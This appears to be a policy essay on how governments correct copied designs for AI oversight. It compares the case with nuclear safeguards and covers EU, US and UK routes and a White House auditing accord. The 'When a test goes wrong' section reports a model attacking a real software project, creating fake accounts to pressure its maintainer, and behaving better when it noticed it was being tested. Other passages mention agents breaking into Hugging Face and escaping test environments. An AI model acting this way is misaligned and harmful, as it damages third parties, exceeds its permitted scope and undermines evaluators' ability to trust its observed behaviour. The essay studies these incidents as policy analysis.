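Nuclear safeguards are the clearest example of countries correcting a shared assumption. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard inspection agreement dates from 1971. Inspectors work partly like accountants. At each plant they calculate

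material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20, ships 15 and ends with 104.5, half a kilogram is missing. Inspectors then judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. This method works well for plants the government has declared, but it doesn't count material at a secret plant with its own supply of uranium, so the accounts can balance even if such a plant exists.

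The IAEA had wider legal powers than it used. The safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in a country and allowed special inspections beyond the declared sites. But industrial states such as West Germany and Japan had wanted limits on routine access, partly to protect commercial secrets, and the agency came to check only declared material. In 1981 Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector, resigned and told a US Senate committee that Iraq could evade the safeguards, but the system did not change for another decade.

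Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors who regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found it in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far broader access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections had not covered.

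The repair took six years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Inspectors uncover Iraq's secret programme |
| 1992 | The IAEA's board confirms its right to inspect undeclared sites and asks for plant designs before construction starts |
| 1993 | North Korea refuses a special inspection; the IAEA begins a two-year programme to strengthen safeguards |
| 1995 | The board approves the measures that need no new legal authority |
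| May 1997 | The board approves the Model Additional Protocol, which adds new legal powers |

The Additional Protocol shifted the focus of inspections from accounting for declared nuclear material to checking whether a state's declaration is complete. A state has to report much more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and soil. Tiny particles of enriched uranium in these samples can reveal work that the state did not declare.

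The new powers bind only states that accept them. Australia was the first to accept them, in 1997, but the American protocol took effect only in 2009. About 100 states had a protocol in force by 2010, and about 140 by the mid-2020s. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had still not accepted one 25 years after the model text. Brazil objected to taking on more duties while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

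The protocol has produced results where states applied it. South Korea's entered into force in February 2004, and that August the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a very small amount of uranium four years earlier. The protocol's limits are visible in Iran, where an exiled opposition group exposed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran then applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 until 2006 and from 2016 until 2021, and stopped both times when relations with other powers worsened.

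### What set off the corrections

| Design | Trigger | Who bore the cost | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory agencies (finance) | Banking crisis of 2008 | Taxpayers who rescued banks; firms that pay regulators' fees | Some bodies replaced, general design kept |
| Central banks | High inflation; lenders' conditions | Households, through inflation and then high interest rates | Independent in law in many countries, but reversible in practice |
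| State reform in poor countries | Often none | Citizens with poor services; donors | Scattered local successes |
| Nuclear safeguards | Discovery of Iraq's programme | States and companies, through reporting and access; IAEA staff on a nearly flat budget | About 140 states, with important absentees |

Knowing about a weakness was rarely enough to correct it. Richter described the gap in nuclear safeguards ten years before Iraq's programme came to light, and isomorphic mimicry has continued despite years of research documenting it. Correction came more readily when a failure was visible and clearly the institution's responsibility. Shoppers see inflation in their bills, and Iraq's enrichment equipment could not be explained as a measurement error. But failures of state reform are spread over many villages and years, so no single event forces a donor to change its methods.

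The people harmed when a regulator failed were often not those who had chosen its design. The IAEA's failure in Iraq did less harm than the others because inspectors found the programme before Iraq had a weapon. But they found it only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council could impose access. Under the ordinary rules, a state could hide a programme by leaving it out of its declaration. An AI institute that tests only the models developers choose to submit has much the same weakness, and no equivalent of the Security Council can compel access to the rest.

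These four cases suggest that governments seldom abandon a widespread type of institution outright. They more often add powers, split a body or change its leadership. The cases can't be used to estimate how likely AI oversight is to correct itself, because there are only four and researchers study famous failures more than little-noticed repairs.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology. The physics of enriching uranium changed little in the six years between the discovery in Iraq and the Additional Protocol, so the new rules still fitted the problem. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in AI efficiency, which would compound to a factor of nearly 47,000 (6⁶) over six years. That rate may not last, but a correction as slow as the IAEA's could still arrive when the models that prompted it are obsolete.

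AI oversight is easier to correct in one respect, because there are few companies to regulate. The IAEA had to persuade well over a hundred governments, each of which could refuse. Most leading AI developers are American companies, and the United States can bind them with a single law. But having so few companies also gives each one more influence over its overseers. Britain's institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, while Turkey's central bank can learn the inflation rate without asking any commercial bank for permission.

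Hidden uranium enrichment is also easier to detect than a hidden AI model. Enrichment takes large plants and leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. Training a frontier model needs large data centres too, but the finished model is a file that a company can copy to another site in hours. Inspectors cannot find out what the model is able to do by taking physical samples from the building.

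## What allows a copied design to be corrected?

A government corrects a policy when it changes the policy because of evidence that it works badly. A correction can loosen a rule as well as tighten one, since a test that never finds anything uses money that could pay for a better one. Many changes to AI oversight had other causes, such as an election or a wish to please an ally.

Nuclear safeguards were corrected only after a secret weapons programme was discovered, and the correction took another six years. By December 2026, governments had several other ways to correct AI oversight, but most were too new to have produced much.

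### Four kinds of gradual change

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen (2005) argued in *Beyond Continuity* that institutions change a great deal through small steps that attract little attention, as well as through crises. Other writers on path dependence often describe institutions as stable until a crisis disrupts them. James Mahoney and Thelen (2010) distinguished four kinds of change in *Explaining Institutional Change*.

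In displacement, a new rule replaces the old one. Trump revoked the duty to report large training runs, and 17 months later introduced a voluntary scheme based on classified tests. In layering, lawmakers leave the existing arrangement in place and add to it. California did this when it let companies keep writing their own safety frameworks but required them to publish and follow what they wrote.

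Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has drifted, because developers can now train some of the best models with less compute. In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose, as the Trump administration did with the US centre.

Mahoney and Thelen also tried to predict which kind of change would occur, based on whether defenders of the existing rule can block its replacement and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation.

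| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The US federal cases fit the theory well. A president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's approval, and the reporting duty was fairly precise, so displacement was easy. No statute protected the US centre, and its broad task of testing models and supporting standards could serve many purposes. California's threshold fits less well. Opponents can block a new law in California, but a numerical threshold leaves almost no room for interpretation, so the theory predicts layering instead of drift. Layering may still happen if California adds the proposed baseline standards and leaves the number in place.

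These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it. They suggest that lawmakers who want to correct an unpopular or outdated rule will often find it easier to add something than to remove the original.

### Scheduled reviews in Brussels

The European Union planned for correction from the start. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Commission expects to review the code for general-purpose AI at least every two years, which would put the first review by mid-2027. Each developer that signed the code must reassess its framework at least once a year.

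The yearly reassessment can correct one company's thresholds quickly, but it cannot change the requirements that apply to every signatory, such as the list of four risks they must assess. Changing that list means redrafting the code. Hundreds of people took part in drafting the first version, which took more than nine months and appeared about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. A second version should be quicker because most of the text exists, but the companies will again lobby over every duty.

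No company can formally veto a revision, but a developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and then show in another way that it complies with the Act. If several large developers threatened to leave, the AI Office would have a strong reason to soften the new text. The review clause doesn't favour stricter rules over looser ones, so the same procedure could add a fifth risk or remove one of the four.

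### Legal footing and legal power

A statute could make an AI safety institute permanent, with a defined mission and perhaps a protected budget. It could also give the institute power to demand access to models. A statute can do either without the other, and American bills have mostly offered permanence.

In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both would have established the US centre, or a body much like it, in law without making it a regulator. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. A statute might have protected the centre's public reports, but it might also have fixed its 2024 priorities, set before agents that could break into company networks had become a pressing concern.

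In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further by proposing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which has nuclear laboratories, and would fine those that deployed a system without taking part at least $1 million a day. The bill would leave the existing centre unchanged.

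Either house of Congress can stop such a bill, and the president can veto it. At the end of September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A federal law could also weaken protection overall if Congress used it to override stricter state laws.

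In Britain, by contrast, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, and Labour promised binding rules in 2024. Computer Weekly reported that, before the election that year, the Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the UK institute would receive statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

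The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, rejected that approach on 14 September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee objected that developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a risk or prevent harm. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), added that British regulators have no power to test a system before release or to stop its release. The committee wanted the law to ban some uses and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights.

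This proposal would correct both the narrow remit of the first institutes and their lack of powers. The committee was most concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, subjects that the UK institute's early tests left out. But a regulator responsible for every use of AI would need far more staff than a testing body, and it could easily spend its first years on hiring algorithms and face recognition instead of frontier models.

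A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focused on frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, it praised the UK institute but identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no statutory powers of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also acknowledged that companies outside Britain's jurisdiction make most of the leading models.

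UK ministers have not ruled out a law. In a letter of 23 September, AI minister Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government had declined to support a private bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower national security measures.

The government's formal response to the human rights committee was due on 14 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government published it on 20 November and stressed the role of existing regulators. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, complained that the response had not appeared, so the campaigners may have drafted the letter earlier. On 30 November, Prime Minister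 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He gave no timetable for a bill.

The British case therefore doesn't fit the idea that defenders of the first design are blocking its replacement. The government could introduce a bill and has chosen to wait. Waiting is partly justified because a British law might achieve little without American cooperation. But the government could require access before release in Britain without every country's agreement, and it could write the duty narrowly enough to cover only a few developers.

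### Auditors by the end of December

The White House's accord of 29 September 2026 takes a quicker route. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, because it adds people who check a company's safety work without replacing the company's framework or the government's tests.

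The accord contained no deadlines. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

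Three months from signature to the first deadline is fast compared with any statute, but hiring an auditor only starts the audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish their findings. Each company will also have its own minimum standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets standards that are weak.

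Who chooses and pays the auditor matters too. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

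Smoke is easier to measure than the risk that a model will escape control, so AI auditors may honestly disagree, whereas the pollution auditors lied. That makes independence more important, because outsiders will find it harder to tell a generous judgement from a dishonest one. The White House could use the Gujarat method without a new law by asking the six companies to pay into a common fund and accept the auditors it assigned.

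Any of the six companies can leave the accord without a legal penalty, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The audits could also reduce protection if companies cited a clean report as a reason not to legislate. But the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A few months of audits would give officials some evidence about what a binding version should require.

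### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to agree an international accord, the Manchester Compact, while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The public should be able to trust that AI does good, including in science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

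The immediate reason was a letter from the UK institute, which Burnham read to MPs on 30 November. In a passage reproduced in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was accelerating development. The institute also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Correction worked partly as the founders intended, because a body without powers gave ministers a technical warning and the prime minister acted on it within a day.

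Burnham started a negotiation. The UK institute is to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and leaders would agree the compact in November 2027. He acknowledged that governments might have to act sooner. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so any large member could block the text or ignore it afterwards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

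The compact could repair one weakness of the Seoul Statement, which left governments free to found an institute that only wrote guidance, because incident reporting and independent checks are more specific. But Britain would be asking other countries to agree that experts can check developers when its own institute cannot require this. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries and to companies, which could spread the voluntary design further before anyone corrects it. A vague agreement might even weaken protection if a government cited it as proof of having done enough.

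### When a test goes wrong

In July 2026 the UK institute itself had an accident. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In October it published its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

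The model attacked a stranger's project, which the test environment should have kept it from reaching. With the model's safeguards off, safety depended heavily on isolating the test from the outside world. The Network's new guidance on cutting off internet access did not cover agents, which are the systems most likely to do damage when connected.

The institute then replayed the accident's scenario as an experiment. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

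That improved the method, because future models can now be tested in a situation that is known to have gone wrong. There is no clear public evidence that other institutes changed their procedures in response, though they may have done so without announcing it, since institutes publish little about how they isolate dangerous tests. The Network's planned work on agents would be the natural place to record the lesson for everyone.

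An institute can tighten its own test environment in days without asking a minister or a company. It can also overreact, for example by cutting every test off from the internet. It would then learn less about agents that people will use online, and its tests would look more artificial to the models.

Other failures that summer had more effect on politicians. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later cited agents that had escaped from test environments as a reason for its proposals. So the incidents made it easier to argue for a law, but the government still preferred to wait.

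Learning from failure depends on somebody reporting it, and an institute that admits a mistake may lose the trust of the companies whose models it needs. California and the European code require developers, but not government testers, to report failures. In British aviation, a separate branch investigates accidents without assigning blame, and the regulator does not control its findings. AI testing has no established equivalent, so the UK institute investigated its own accident alongside the company whose model had caused it.

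### Speed, vetoes and direction

| Route | Likely speed | Who can block it | How it could loosen protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the European code | About every two years | The Commission; developers, in part, by refusing to sign | Removing a risk or softening a duty |
| American statute | Years, with no certain end | Either house of Congress or the president | Overriding stricter state laws |
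| British statute | Perhaps a year once ministers decide | The government | Replacing tougher proposals with a weak duty |
| Audits under the accord | Months | Each company, for itself | Giving companies an argument against regulation |
| Manchester Compact | November 2027 at the earliest | Any large G20 member | Setting a minimum that governments treat as enough |
| Changes after an accident | Days to months | The institute's own managers | Making tests safer but less informative |

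The fastest ways to correct a design are fast because one organisation controls them, but that organisation can undo the correction just as quickly. Correcting a design by statute takes much longer, but a company cannot withdraw from a statute when competition increases. A government that wants both speed and durability could put the power to demand access in a statute and leave the list of tests to guidance, which officials can revise as models change.

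Under some British Acts, ministers can issue urgent regulations that take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a few weeks. Ministers used this procedure often during the Covid pandemic. An AI Act could let them tighten a safety rule this way but require Parliament's approval before they loosened one. This would help if missing a danger is a worse mistake than keeping an unnecessary rule. But it would let unnecessary rules pile up, so the tighter rules would need expiry dates.

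### The case for different designs

Governments can also find errors by trying different designs and comparing the results. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin called this "experimentalist governance" in *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of European Union policymaking. They describe a four-step cycle. Central and local bodies first agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then choose their own methods. In return for this freedom, they report their results and explain them to their peers. Finally, everyone revises the goals and methods based on what they have learned.

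The AI Office and the UK institute could be two arms of such an experiment. The Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, while the institute still relies on consent. For each model that both bodies test, officials could record how long before release each body received it, whether it got a version without safeguards, and what it found. If the Office learned more, British MPs would have a much better argument for statutory access. If companies sent engineers to work with the institute but dealt with the Office through lawyers, the Office would have a reason to keep some of its testing voluntary.

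This comparison would be far from a clean experiment, because the two bodies also differ in staff, budget and relations with Washington. It would still be more informative than the current arguments, which rely mostly on what each side expects companies to do. The Network already compares test results, but not the legal arrangements that give members access to models. Publishing a yearly table of when each member received each model would take very little effort, unless companies objected.

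Sabel and Zeitlin expected their method to work where nobody is sure of the right answer and no single actor can impose one. AI oversight clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. A request from the White House was enough to suspend Britain's early access in September, and it is hard for a country to run an experiment that another government can stop.

Developers object that different rules multiply their work. For example, California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York gives 72 hours, and the European code sets deadlines from two to 15 days depending on the harm. A company can meet all of these by working to the shortest deadline, which adds little work. It has much more to do when governments define an incident differently or want separate tests of the same model, and this burden is heaviest for small developers. Governments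 could reduce it by accepting one another's test results while keeping their own rules on how to act on them.

The other objection is that variety weakens joint action. Governments with a common rule can refuse a company's demands together, but if they have ten different rules, the company can offer each of them a separate deal. The case for variety also depends on a failed experiment harming mainly the place that tried it. This isn't true when a developer publishes a model's weights, because one permissive country would be enough to undo the caution of all the others.

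The argument for a common minimum is therefore strongest for irreversible releases and weakest for testing methods and the design of institutes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed irreversible releases among its ten gaps. Only one of the Manchester Compact's four guardrails, the aim of keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, is relevant to published weights, and Burnham has not proposed a specific rule for them.
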